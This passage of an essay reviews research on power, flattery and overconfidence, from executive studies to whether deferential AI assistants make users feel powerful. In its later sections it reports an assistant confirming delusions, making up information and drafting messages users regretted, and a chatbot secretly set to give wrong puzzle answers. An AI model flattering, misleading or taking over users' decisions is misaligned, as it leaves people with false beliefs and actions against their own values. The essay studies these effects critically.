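Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, reported much larger effects from the same recall task. In their second experiment, 132 students estimated the money in jars of coins. The high-power group gave advice an average weight of 0.14, and the low-power group gave it 0.63. In the tuition example, those weights would move a guess of $30,000 to $31,400 and $36,300 respectively. The effect size (d) is about 1.4, roughly three times that in See and colleagues' third study. When the adviser had practised the task, high-power participants ignored the advice completely on 75.5 per cent of their judgements, compared with 9.4 per cent in the low-power group.

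Tost and colleagues argued that expert advice threatens a powerful person's standing, so she competes with the expert, becomes surer of her own answer and rejects the advice. In their third experiment, participants with an adviser from the top 5 per cent rated their competitiveness at 5.70 out of 7 if they had recalled having power and 4.32 if they had recalled lacking it. The two groups hardly differed when the adviser was average. In the fourth experiment, all 202 participants recalled having power. Those who expected to compete later with an expert adviser ignored the expert on 38.7 per cent of judgements, compared with 15.1 per cent for those who expected to cooperate.

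These results would be important if we could rely on the data. The second author, Francesca Gino, was a professor at Harvard Business School until the university revoked her tenure in May 2025. *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (Carapezza, 2025) reports that an internal investigation had found falsified data in her research on lying and cheating. Gino denies the allegations and sued Harvard. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight of her claims without deciding whether she had committed misconduct, according to *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026). *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports that she has since asked him to reconsider one claim and that Harvard's defamation counterclaim is still pending.

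Harvard's findings do not cover the power experiments. They concern papers from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, and the 2012 paper is about whether people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in. But six of Gino's co-authors set up a project called Many Co-Authors, which asked all 143 of her co-authors whether she had helped collect the data for each study they had published with her. Its entry for the power paper lists her as involved in collecting data for all four experiments, and both of her co-authors on the paper responded. According to the project, nobody has vetted the answers, and it does not judge whether any data are sound.

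Neither Gino's involvement nor a large effect proves that the data are false. For the 2020 paper, Harvard's investigators could compare the published file with the original records in Gino's survey account. Simmons (2024), in *Harvard’s Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, used the two versions to work out how someone had changed the data to produce the published result. Unless someone checks the power experiments in a similar way or repeats them independently, it is safest to give them no weight. The better evidence that power reduces the use of advice is then the more modest effects found by See and colleagues, whose work did not involve Gino. The competition theory and the hopeful finding about cooperation are left without reliable support.

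### Power and the illusion of understanding

Körner and colleagues examined a different illusion in three preregistered studies, with hypotheses and plans published before data collection. People tend to think they understand everyday devices until someone asks them to explain one. Participants rated their understanding of things such as zips and sewing machines, wrote an explanation, and then rated their understanding again. Any drop in the second rating showed how much they had overrated their understanding at first. The researchers tested whether the drop would be larger among people who felt powerful.

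They replaced the recall task with imagined situations. In the first study, 163 participants imagined either choosing a flatmate for a large apartment (high power) or urgently needing a room in an unattractive one (low power). Among those who rated devices, self-rated understanding fell by 0.51 points on a 7-point scale in the high-power group and 0.20 in the low-power group. In the second study, 202 participants imagined either hiring for a student consultancy or applying for a job there. The drop was slightly, but not significantly, larger in the low-power group. In the third study, with 242 participants, scores on a sense-of-power questionnaire were unrelated to the drop.

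Across the 607 participants, the average correlation between power and the illusion was 0.07 (95 per cent interval −0.01 to 0.16), equivalent to a d of about 0.14. Weak manipulations can't explain this result. In the second study, one group rated their current feelings of power at 4.65 on a 7-point scale and the other at 2.32, a very large difference (d = 2.25) that had almost no effect on the illusion. The prizes for good performance in that study may have made the high-power group take more care, but the third study gave no such prizes and found no effect either.

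The abstract nevertheless states that power led to general overconfidence. This claim comes from an analysis in the first study that was not preregistered. About 80 participants rated how well they knew procedures, such as how to tie a tie or cook pasta, and then described them. Five trained judges rated the descriptions on the same scale. The high-power group gave itself 4.43 and received 3.88 from the judges, while the low-power group gave itself 4.24 and received 4.20. The high-power group overrated itself more mainly because its descriptions were worse. The judges scored them 0.32 points lower than the other group's, while its self-ratings were only 0.19 points higher. The high-power participants, who had just imagined choosing a flatmate, may have put less effort into their descriptions.

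So this work neither replicates nor refutes the experiments on bets and advice. Körner and colleagues suggest that power may inflate confidence mainly when nothing, such as having to write an explanation, prompts people to notice the gaps in their knowledge. This would fit earlier research they cite, in which negative feedback removed the effect of power on overconfidence. It would also suggest an easy remedy for overconfident users, which is to have them explain their plan in detail before they act on it. But the researchers proposed this idea after seeing their results, and it still needs its own test.

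A preregistered repeat of See and colleagues' third study would be more useful. The original had only about 85 people in each group, and its effect on confidence was barely significant in the comparison with the neutral group (p = 0.048). A new study would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect on advice as large as the original one between those two groups, and several times as many if the true effect were half as large.

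### The prediction for AI users

If a deferential assistant makes people feel powerful, this research predicts that its users will be surer of their own judgements and give less weight to other people's advice. The effect on a single decision might be small. Suppose the café owner expects 200 customers on the opening day of her second branch, and a friend who runs the bakery next door expects 120. If she gave her friend's estimate the neutral group's weight of 0.26, she would lower her own to about 179. With the high-power group's weight of 0.19, she would lower it to about 185. A difference of six customers would do her little harm, but the same bias could matter more if it affected every decision about the lease, the staff and the loan.

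Apart from any effect of power, she might take less advice from people because she has already asked the assistant and sees no need to ask anyone else. In that case she might follow the assistant's advice closely, whereas if she feels powerful, she would probably discount its advice too. See and colleagues also suspected that power matters less when advice arrives before people have formed a view of their own. If so, an owner who works out her plan with an agreeable assistant before showing it to her friend is asking for the friend's advice when power is more likely to make her discount it.

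The added confidence should also extend to things the assistant hasn't praised. Participants in a study by See and colleagues wrote about an unrelated memory of power and became surer of their guesses about jars of coins. If the café owner becomes surer only that her second branch will succeed, the assistant's agreement is enough to explain it, but a feeling of power becomes a more plausible explanation if she also becomes surer of her guesses about the coins in her tip jar, which she has never discussed with the assistant.

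## Executives who are flattered and agreed with

An experimenter can make someone feel powerful for half an hour, but the chief executive of a large company has power for years, and many of the people around her stand to gain by praising and agreeing with her. If being agreed with makes people overrate their own judgement, it should happen to executives, whose mistakes often become public.

In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) measured how much flattery and agreement chief executives received, then followed their companies for several years.

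### Counting compliments

In January 2001 the researchers wrote to the chief executives of 1,350 American public companies with sales above $100 million, and 572 replied. The researchers then removed those who left within three years and those whose outside directors gave too few answers, for a final sample of 451. They also surveyed 7,683 people in a position to flatter these executives, of whom 3,135 replied. Most were outside directors or executives at other companies, and only a small share were the chief executives' own subordinates.

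These colleagues reported how often in the past year they had done six things, such as slightly exaggerating the chief executive's insight in a compliment, or agreeing with a view they did not fully share. On average, each colleague had given 3.64 exaggerated compliments on strategic insight and had agreed in this way 3.31 times. A chief executive with ten such colleagues would hear about 36 of these compliments a year. Surveying the flatterers made sense because only they know when a compliment is exaggerated. The executives' own counts of the compliments they had received closely matched their colleagues' reports.

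The executives answered five questions comparing their strategic judgement and leadership with those of other chief executives, on a scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". Colleagues answered the same questions about them. An executive's overconfidence was the self-rating minus the colleagues' average rating. This measure is closest to overplacement, but it relies on colleagues' opinions, so an excellent executive whom they underestimated would also count as overconfident.

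Executives who received more flattery overrated themselves more. The correlation was 0.24, roughly equivalent to a d of 0.5. The link looks stronger in the full statistical model, where the t value (the estimate divided by its standard error) is 9.5. A correlation of 0.24 among 451 people would give a t value of about 5.2. The simple correlation seems the safer estimate.

This link between flattery and overconfidence must come mainly from how the executives rated themselves, because the amount of flattery was almost unrelated to colleagues' private opinions of them (a correlation of −0.03). Had the two been related, the method could have created the link artificially, since a colleague with a low opinion of an executive has to exaggerate more to pay the same compliment, and that low opinion also makes the executive look more overconfident.

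### From flattery to dismissal

Park and colleagues expected overconfident executives to stick with failing strategies because they would blame poor results on the economy or on subordinates. They measured how much each company's strategy changed over the next two years by tracking shifts in its debt, the range of industries it worked in, and its spending on areas such as advertising, research and equipment. When a company was doing worse than its competitors, executives who overrated themselves changed its strategy less. Companies that changed less then performed worse, and poor performance made their executives more likely to be dismissed.

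The researchers estimated that, at companies performing one standard deviation below average, one standard deviation more flattery raised the chance of dismissal by 64 per cent. This increase is relative, so a 5 per cent risk would rise to 8.2 per cent.

That estimate depends on a chain of several correlations, and overconfidence may be a minor part of it. Strategic change had a correlation of −0.29 with flattery and −0.26 with overconfidence. If flattery affected strategy only by making executives overconfident, the expected correlation between flattery and change would be about −0.06 (0.24 × −0.26). This calculation is rough, since the theory predicts a stronger effect in struggling companies, but it leaves most of the link between flattery and change unexplained. Colleagues who flatter may also never press for change, in which case the strategy would stay the same whatever the executive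 thought of herself.

Flattered executives changed less than the others, but apparently not because they heard less bad news. The researchers asked how often colleagues had passed on negative information about the company's performance, competitors and reputation, and found no relation between this and flattery. If the same is true of people who use AI assistants, an assistant could make the café owner overconfident by praising her judgement, even if it reported every unwelcome fact about her second branch.

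### Takeovers and press praise

Earlier research on overconfident executives concentrated on takeovers. Roll (1986), in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, proposed that buyers pay too much because they trust their own valuations over the market's. Suppose the market correctly values a company at $100 million, and ten potential buyers make their own estimates, with random errors that have a standard deviation of $10 million. The highest of the ten will average about $115 million. The buyer who made that estimate has overestimated the most and is also the most likely to bid. A modest executive would wonder why nobody else values the company so highly, but an executive with hubris would bid anyway.

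Hayward and Hambrick (1997) tested this idea on 106 large acquisitions. They inferred hubris from the buyer's recent performance, recent press praise for its chief executive, and the chief executive's self-importance. All three were associated with paying a higher premium over the market price. The buyer's shareholders tended to lose more when the hubris scores and premiums were higher.

According to *Toads and acquisitions* (2008), a blog post by a former colleague of Hayward, each highly favourable article about a chief executive raised the premium paid for an acquisition by 4.8 per cent, which would be $48 million on a billion-dollar acquisition. The dollar figure assumes that the 4.8 per cent is a share of the acquired company's value. If it is a share of the premium, a 50 per cent premium on a billion-dollar company would rise by $24 million.

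Later evidence on press praise is mixed. *Performance deviations and acquisition premiums* (2016) reports that celebrity chief executives tended to pay smaller premiums for acquisitions, except when their companies' earlier results had differed from the industry average. In the survey by Park and colleagues, press praise seemed to make executives stick to their strategies, but the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for flattery by colleagues. They suggest that executives respect other executives' opinions more than journalists'. If so, flattery from an assistant should affect people more when they think the assistant is competent.

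*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) measured chief executives' overconfidence by how they handled their own share options. Companies often pay chief executives partly in these options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually for up to ten years. Because their salary and reputation already depend on the company, executives should normally use the options once the shares have risen enough, then sell the shares and invest elsewhere. The paper classified executives as overconfident if they kept options until the final year even though the shares were worth at least 40 per cent more than the fixed price.

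The study covered 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Overconfident chief executives made at least one acquisition in 16.3 per cent of their years in charge, compared with 10.6 per cent for the others, so their odds of making one were 65 per cent higher. In the three days around the announcement of a bid, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90 per cent if its chief executive was overconfident and 0.12 per cent if not. For a buyer worth $5 billion, the difference is $39 million. About a tenth of the executives accounted for a little under half of shareholders' losses around bids.

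On average, these executives would have done better by exercising their options earlier and investing the proceeds in an index of large American companies, so knowing something good about the company does not easily explain why they waited. Acquisitions increased most clearly among those who lost money by waiting. Executives who liked risk might also wait, but that would not easily explain why investors reacted badly to their bids or why they preferred to pay in cash. An executive who thinks the market undervalues her company would be reluctant to pay with its shares.

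Malmendier and Tate make a good case that overconfidence leads to bad takeovers. But they did not measure flattery, and their measure of overconfidence does not identify its cause. An executive might have held her options too long because colleagues had praised her for years, or because she had always been overconfident.

### Hubris as a syndrome

David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed in 2009 that power itself can cause a disorder, which they called hubris syndrome. They listed 14 symptoms. A diagnosis requires at least three, including at least one of five that they considered unique to the syndrome:

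- identifying oneself with the nation or organisation
- speaking of oneself in the third person or as "we"
- certainty that history or God will vindicate one's decisions
- restlessness, recklessness and impulsiveness
- such faith in the rightness of a broad vision that cost and practicality no longer seem to matter.

Most of the other nine symptoms of hubris syndrome overlap with narcissistic personality disorder. Owen and Davidson thought the syndrome develops after someone gains power, is more likely when they have held it for a long time with few constraints, and usually fades after they leave power. They studied a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and judged that several had developed it, including David Lloyd George and Margaret Thatcher.

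Critics doubt that anyone can diagnose a leader from biographies. Biographers choose memorable episodes and know how the story ended, and a gamble looks more reckless once it has failed. The American Psychiatric Association tells its members not to give professional opinions about public figures they have not examined. Owen was also judging politicians of his own era, and he led a rival party during part of Thatcher's time in office.

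The threshold is also low. If each symptom appeared in one biography in ten, independently of the others, about one leader in eight would qualify by chance. Real symptoms tend to occur together, so this calculation only illustrates how easily one can find three of the 14 in a long, well-documented life.

Research on companies has similar problems. *The origin of failure* (2017) describes managerial hubris as overconfidence mixed with excessive pride, and lists Enron, WorldCom and Parmalat among the failures anecdotally blamed on it. Such a list leaves out equally proud executives whose companies did well. *The dark and bright sides of hubris*, which assesses the concept for management research, finds the term used for a range of different constructs.

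The most useful claim in Owen and Davidson's proposal is that the symptoms fade when power ends. Researchers could test it by giving the same people questionnaires before, during and after their time in office. If the symptoms increased in office and faded afterward, a lifelong personality trait would be a poor explanation.

### Were they like that before?

Executives may be overconfident because confident people become executives. Kowalzick (2023), in *Overconfident CEOs in Dire Straits*, notes a puzzle: researchers have documented many harms from overconfident chief executives, yet acknowledge that many companies appoint them. Boards may mistake confidence for competence, or may want someone bold. If boards always chose the more confident of two equally able finalists, chief executives would be about 0.56 standard deviations more confident than the average finalist, even if the job had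 no effect on their confidence.

People who become chief executives differ in personality. strategy+business' *The Line between Confidence and Hubris* describes research by Chatterjee and Hambrick on 111 chief executives in the computer industry. Those with narcissistic traits made more and larger acquisitions, and their companies' results fluctuated more.

Selection of this kind could explain why chief executives as a group think highly of themselves. Park and colleagues, however, compared chief executives with one another and found more overconfidence among those who received more flattery. Selection explains this less well, because confident executives would have to attract more flattery.

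Colleagues soon learn that an arrogant boss likes praise and punishes criticism. INSEAD Knowledge gives the example of Dunlap, a chief executive who had to compensate investors after a fraud. People said he intimidated other managers, who may have thought it safest to flatter him.

Park and colleagues checked for this possibility. They had ratings from two consecutive years for 313 executives, and their results hardly changed when they adjusted for how much each executive had overrated himself or herself a year earlier. Adjusting for narcissism or for the executive's need for deference also made little difference. This is better evidence than a single survey could give. But questionnaires measure personality imperfectly, and colleagues who have worked with an executive for ten years may respond to traits that the questionnaires miss.

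Company success can't explain much of the link between flattery and overconfidence. Executives of successful companies overrated themselves slightly more (a correlation of 0.18), but success had almost no relation to flattery (0.06). Success also doesn't seem to have justified the executives' confidence, since the confident executives' companies did worse after keeping their strategies.

*When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns (2026)* argues that overconfident chief executives can deliver higher returns for shareholders in acquisition waves, when many companies are buying others. That would make overconfidence less harmful in some markets, but it wouldn't show whether flattery causes overconfidence.

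The laboratory experiments on confidence and advice avoid the selection problem, but participants have power only briefly, and most just recall a time when they had it. The executive research studies people with real power who receive real flattery, but without random assignment. It seems more likely than not that flattery makes some executives more overconfident, but arrogance probably attracts flattery too, and the survey results don't show how much each contributes to the correlation of 0.24.

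### What restrains executives

Independent boards seem to limit the effect of a chief executive's overconfidence on takeovers. In the acquisitions that Hayward and Hambrick studied, hubris was more strongly linked to premiums when many directors were company insiders and when the chief executive also chaired the board. Malmendier and Tate found that companies with boards of 12 or fewer members made fewer acquisitions, but only if the companies had plenty of cash. Later research found that boards dominated by outsiders, if not too large, weakened the link between chief executives' overconfidence and acquisitions.

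The survey by Park and colleagues gives less reason to rely on boards. Their index of board independence did not significantly predict how much flattery executives received or how much they changed their strategies, and some of the flatterers were directors themselves. A board can refuse to approve a takeover, but directors have a harder time stopping colleagues from flattering a chief executive or noticing that the executive has failed to reconsider a plan.

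Outside advice was more clearly linked to changing strategy. Executives changed their strategies more if they often sought advice from people who weren't their friends, or whose professional background differed from their own. This may be because such advisers raise objections that friends avoid, or because executives who already want to change look for new ideas. Seeking this kind of advice was only slightly correlated with overconfidence (−0.08 and −0.07), so it may help executives change their plans without making them much less overconfident. By this evidence, the café owner might learn more about her second branch from an accountant she barely knows than from her friend at the bakery.

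Human flatterers can also turn on the person they flatter. Research by Keeves, Westphal and McDonald, described in INSEAD Knowledge, found that managers who flatter their chief executive quickly come to resent that person. The managers around Dunlap were quick to help investigators. Such reactions come too late to prevent a bad decision, but an executive who knows about them has a reason to distrust praise.

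### Being in control and being agreed with

Chief executives have control over people and hear a lot of agreement, and the two are connected because colleagues flatter those who can recommend them for board seats and jobs. In a survey by Park and colleagues, executives with prestigious board appointments, degrees and club memberships received more flattery, especially from people of lower standing. A compliment from someone who wants a favour may remind an executive of her influence. It could then raise her sense of power as well as her opinion of her own judgement, but the survey did not measure sense of power.

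Someone who uses a chatbot has mainly the agreement. The café owner's assistant praises her plan without wanting a recommendation.

Some evidence suggests that agreement is enough, even without power. Most of the flatterers in the survey did not work for the executive they flattered, and the results were much the same without those who did. Flattery evidently goes with overconfidence even when it comes from people the executive doesn't command, though many of them may still have hoped for her help. Park and colleagues' explanation does not require power either. They argue that people examine praise less critically than other claims and search their memories for past successes that confirm it, which someone with no influence over anybody can also do.

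Other parts of their explanation apply less well to chatbots. Executives hear praise from people they consider experts, and a compliment is more convincing when several people have made it independently. An assistant is a single source, however often it repeats itself, and some users will not consider it an expert on cafés. But it can give more compliments in a week than a colleague gives in a year, and users may be less suspicious of praise from a program because it has no career to advance. Park and colleagues also expect flattery to matter most when there is little clear evidence of how well someone is doing, and the café owner will have little such evidence until her second branch opens.

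The survey covered only the executives' strategic judgement and leadership, which their colleagues had praised, so it can't show whether flattery also made the executives more confident in unrelated guesses. Experiments with chatbots can separate the effects of agreement and control more cleanly, because researchers can vary how much a chatbot agrees with its users without changing users' control over it.

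## Whether people feel powerful when an AI assistant obeys them

A deferential assistant might change people's thinking by making them feel powerful. Much of the research that bears on whether it gives them this feeling concerns voice shopping, in which people tell Amazon's Alexa or a similar assistant what to buy. Several studies link power to the use of an assistant, but this could be because the assistant makes people feel powerful or because people who already feel powerful are happier to give it orders.

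### Power over a voice assistant

Hu, Lu and Wang (2022), in *Experiencing Power over AI*, surveyed users of voice assistants in two waves. Those who felt more power over the assistant saw less risk in shopping through it. This fits Fast and Schroeder's proposal that people may feel powerful when they use AI, but the survey can't show that the assistant was the source of the feeling. A café owner, for example, may expect everyone to do as she asks, including Alexa. Her earlier orders may also have all arrived on time, which could make her feel both safe and in charge.

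In one experiment in *Alexa, order me a pizza!* (Tassiello, Tillotson and Rome, 2021), 226 voice assistant owners imagined ordering either a basic or a gourmet pizza through the assistant. They then did the recall task and rated how willing they would be to place the order. People who had recalled having power gave an average of 5.3 out of 7 for both pizzas. Those who had recalled someone else having power over them gave 4.7 for the basic pizza and 4.3 for the gourmet one, for effect sizes (d) of about 0.4 and 0.6. The power in this experiment came from a memory of dealing with another person, not from using the assistant, and it might have made participants just as willing to order by phone.

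Another of the experiments measured power instead of inducing it. Its 241 participants imagined buying either juice or champagne through an assistant, then filled in an eight-item scale of psychological power. Those buying juice felt more powerful (5.5 out of 7, against 4.8 for champagne) and were more willing to complete the purchase. The difference in felt power accounted for 0.16 points of the 0.9-point gap in willingness.

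This comes closer to showing that an assistant can make people feel powerful, since participants reported the feeling after imagining they were using one. But everyone in the experiment imagined an assistant, and only the drink varied. People may also feel more in charge when they buy juice in a supermarket, because they know which juice they like. Tassiello and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their effects are specific to voice assistants.

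The experiment also reports the same four figures for two different measures. The averages for felt power were 5.5 and 4.8, with standard deviations of 1.9 and 1.3. The results for how much attention people pay to such purchases are identical except that the averages are swapped. This may be a coincidence, but it looks like a copying mistake, and I would not rely much on this experiment without seeing the data.

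### Alexa as a servant

People often describe voice assistants in terms of rank. In *The impact of human-AI relationship perception on voice shopping intentions*, Tschopp and Sassenberg (2024) asked experienced voice shoppers whether they saw the assistant as a servant, a trading partner or something like a friend. Seeing it as a servant was linked to everyday purchases, while seeing it as more of a friend was linked to purchases that people think about more carefully. The survey was done at one point in time, so people may shop by voice because they see Alexa as a servant, or they may see it as a servant because they mostly use it to reorder everyday goods.

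In *Assertive or submissive?*, Koch, Foehr and colleagues varied the assistant's manner. They invented a voice assistant, Slesy, so that German-speaking participants would have no existing opinion of it, and gave it either a submissive or an assertive role. In the first of two online experiments, participants spoke with Slesy while the researchers controlled its replies behind the scenes. In the second, participants listened to a recorded conversation. People were more satisfied with the service when Slesy seemed submissive. This was true even when the matter was personally important, although the researchers had expected an assertive assistant to do better in that case.

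Unlike the survey, these experiments show that a submissive manner can cause satisfaction. But people can be satisfied without feeling powerful. Diners generally prefer a courteous waiter to a bossy one, for example, and few leave the restaurant feeling that they can influence people. A submissive voice may satisfy users simply because it sounds respectful or makes the service seem easier to use.

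### When the assistant acts on its own

An assistant can also make people feel less powerful. Frank and Otterbring (2023), in *Autonomy, Power and the Special Case of Scarcity*, asked people to imagine an AI that looks for the best price on a digital camera. One version notifies the user when it is time to buy, while the other buys the camera itself with the user's money. Among 710 people chosen to represent the American and British populations, average willingness to use the assistant was 4.85 out of 7 for the notifying version and 3.70 for the buying version (d = 0.61).

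The paper reports five experiments with 1,981 people, but only two of them, with 241 and 221 people, measured the sense of power. In the first of these, participants filled in a version of the Personal Sense of Power Scale that Frank and Otterbring had adapted to AI. People who imagined the autonomous assistant were 1.48 points less willing to use it. Adjusting for felt power reduced the gap to 0.92 points, so felt power accounts for the other 0.56 points. Each extra point of felt power went with 0.67 points more willingness, which implies that these people felt less powerful by about 0.56 ÷ 0.67, or 0.8 points on a 7-point scale. Adjusting for self-esteem and mood did not change the result.

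Neither experiment had a group without an assistant, so the difference could arise because the autonomous version made people feel less powerful than usual, or because the version that waits for orders made them feel more powerful. Frank and Otterbring believe that both happened, but they can't establish that by comparing the two versions. If the version that waits for orders did raise people's sense of power, that would be good evidence that obedience can have this effect.

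The adapted scale is also a problem because it includes the statement "I can get the AI to listen to what I say". People who have just read that the AI buys cameras without asking will probably disagree, however powerful they feel, so the scale partly measures how they understood the scenario. An assistant could change how the café owner treats her friend's advice only if it made her feel more powerful in general, not just in relation to the assistant.

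Scarcity also matters. The 221 people in the other experiment imagined buying the camera either on Black Friday, when good options sell out quickly, or at a time when plenty were available. With plenty available, the autonomous assistant again made people feel less powerful, which lowered their willingness to use it. On Black Friday, this indirect effect was close to zero. People may not mind giving up a decision if they would otherwise miss the chance to make it. Most still prefer to keep it, though. When 417 people chose between the two kinds of assistant to help them buy a vacuum cleaner, 15.6 per cent picked the autonomous one in ordinary conditions, and 21.1 per cent did when stock was running out.

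These results matter more now than in 2023, because assistants increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks without asking for approval at each step. An agent can obey a person's order and still take many decisions away from them. Suppose the café owner tells an agent to organise the opening of her second branch. It chooses a printer, books a photographer and orders 200 cups in a colour she would not have picked. She may feel more like a client than a boss, even though the agent did what she asked.

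A user may also get used to delegating to an AI assistant. Managers delegate every day without feeling powerless, perhaps because staff report back and the manager can overrule them. Someone who directs ten agents at once might feel like the head of a department, or might feel unable to keep up with them. How people feel when they imagine buying one camera is weak evidence of which is more likely.

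A general weakness of the shopping experiments is that they rely on imagined scenarios. People may be bad at predicting how powerful they would feel, and reading about an obedient assistant is a weak substitute for giving one orders for weeks. Becker, de Jong and colleagues argue in *Using customized, conversational AI agents in leadership and management research* that researchers no longer need to rely on such scenarios, because free tools let participants talk with a live AI that plays a leader, a colleague or a subordinate. In one of their experiments, an AI leader called Charlie had a little real power over participants, because it rated their social media posts and decided how much of a 50-cent bonus each person received.

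### When users defer to the assistant

The proposal that assistants make people feel powerful assumes that the user is in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases in which users gave up their own judgement. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the study covered 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Language models classified the conversations so that the researchers could look for patterns without reading them.

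Sharma and colleagues consider someone disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This differs from lacking power over other people, since a tyrant who believes his courtiers' lies would count as disempowered. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They also recorded four "amplifying factors", which are not harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely.

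| Category | Type | What a severe case looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Potential | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgement distortion | Potential | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the assistant |
| Action distortion | Potential | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |
| Authority projection | Amplifying factor | The user submits to the assistant as a ruler or a god |
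| Attachment | Amplifying factor | The user no longer knows who they are without the assistant |
| Reliance and dependency | Amplifying factor | The user can't get through the day without the assistant |
| Vulnerability | Amplifying factor | The user is in an acute crisis |

Severe cases were rare. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three kinds, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two kinds appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

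The subject of the conversation made a large difference. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. Software development made up around 40 per cent of all use. By these figures, the café owner runs more risk when she asks whether her husband is being selfish about the second branch than when she asks for a spreadsheet.

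In some conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened. Users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and some went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. In 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

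The rates are rough for other reasons too. When the researchers checked the classifier against human ratings, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of severity. But there were only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a classifier that rated every conversation as mild would meet this standard for all but the severe ones. The check therefore gives little assurance about exactly how common severe cases are. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone over time, and users of other assistants may behave differently.

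Users seemed to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The exceptions were conversations in which users had already acted against their values and often said they regretted it. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why, since the people who rate conversations may have changed, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

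The evidence on authority is the most relevant to power. Some users called Claude "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. This is nearly the opposite of what Fast and Schroeder proposed. But users who treated Claude as an authority more often saw it as an expert or mentor, and Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone, as patients do to doctors, is not harmful in itself.

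In the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations in this part of the analysis, users placed themselves above the AI, and some required it to call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues suggest that this could inflate people's sense of their own authority or control. Because the classifier picked up these users by mistake, the study can't show how many there are, but it does show that there are people who want to command an assistant as well as people who want to obey one.

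### Cognitive surrender

Most users are presumably at neither extreme, but they can still let an assistant do their thinking. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where people hand over one step but keep thinking about the problem.

They tested the idea with puzzles that tempt people into a particular mistake. In a puzzle of this type, a coffee and a biscuit cost $5.50 together, and the coffee costs $5 more than the biscuit. Many people immediately say the biscuit costs 50 cents, but then the coffee would cost $5.50 and the total would be $6. The correct answer is 25 cents.

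In the first of three preregistered experiments, 359 people tried seven puzzles. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT in a window beside the question. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time if it was wrong.

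The second of those figures exaggerates how far people surrendered, because many would have made the same mistake alone. The group that had no assistant, which solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles, provides a more informative comparison. People with access to ChatGPT, whether or not they consulted it, solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong. A wrong answer therefore lowered their success rate by about 14 percentage points, which is still a large effect for a tool they were free to ignore.

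Access to ChatGPT also made people more confident in their answers. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 in the group without it. Some of this was justified, because people with ChatGPT solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles, averaged over right and wrong advice, which was 5 or 6 points more than the other group. But their confidence was nearly 12 points higher, and it did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers.

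The other experiments tested whether circumstances change this. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate, but their accuracy still depended heavily on whether ChatGPT was right. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent for those without these incentives. Much of the surrender therefore seems to come from saving effort, and people can check an assistant's work when they have a reason to.

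Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that turning off thought can be good in many cases, and that the question is when. The experiments deliberately used an assistant that was wrong about half the time. Current assistants would solve nearly all of the same puzzles correctly, so someone who followed one without checking would do better than someone who didn't.

Shaw and Nave measured how much people relied on an AI, not whether they felt powerful, but their results fit poorly with a simple version of the hypothesis that a deferential assistant affects users the way power does. Powerful people tend to discount advice, whereas these participants usually adopted the AI's answer and still became more confident. People can also become confident by relying on a source they trust, so confidence alone is weak evidence that an assistant has made someone feel powerful.

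### The ruler and the adviser

A user can command an assistant and also depend on it, as rulers have done with their officials. A king who can dismiss his treasurer at any moment may still know only what the treasurer tells him about the royal finances. If power comes from other people's dependence, the treasurer has some power over the king, even though the king gives the orders.

In many of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues classified as action distortion, users typed commands such as "write this for me", and Claude produced a finished message, sometimes with instructions about when to send it. The users accepted the message with a word of approval and came back for the next one. Claude made most of the decisions in these conversations, even though it obeyed every order.

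Someone in this position might still feel in control. Fu, Antone and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control*, studied 462 people who wrote with the help of a language model. Locus of control is a person's belief about whether her own actions or outside forces determine what happens to her. Employed participants relied on the AI more and shifted towards believing that they controlled what happened to them, while unemployed participants tended to feel less in control.

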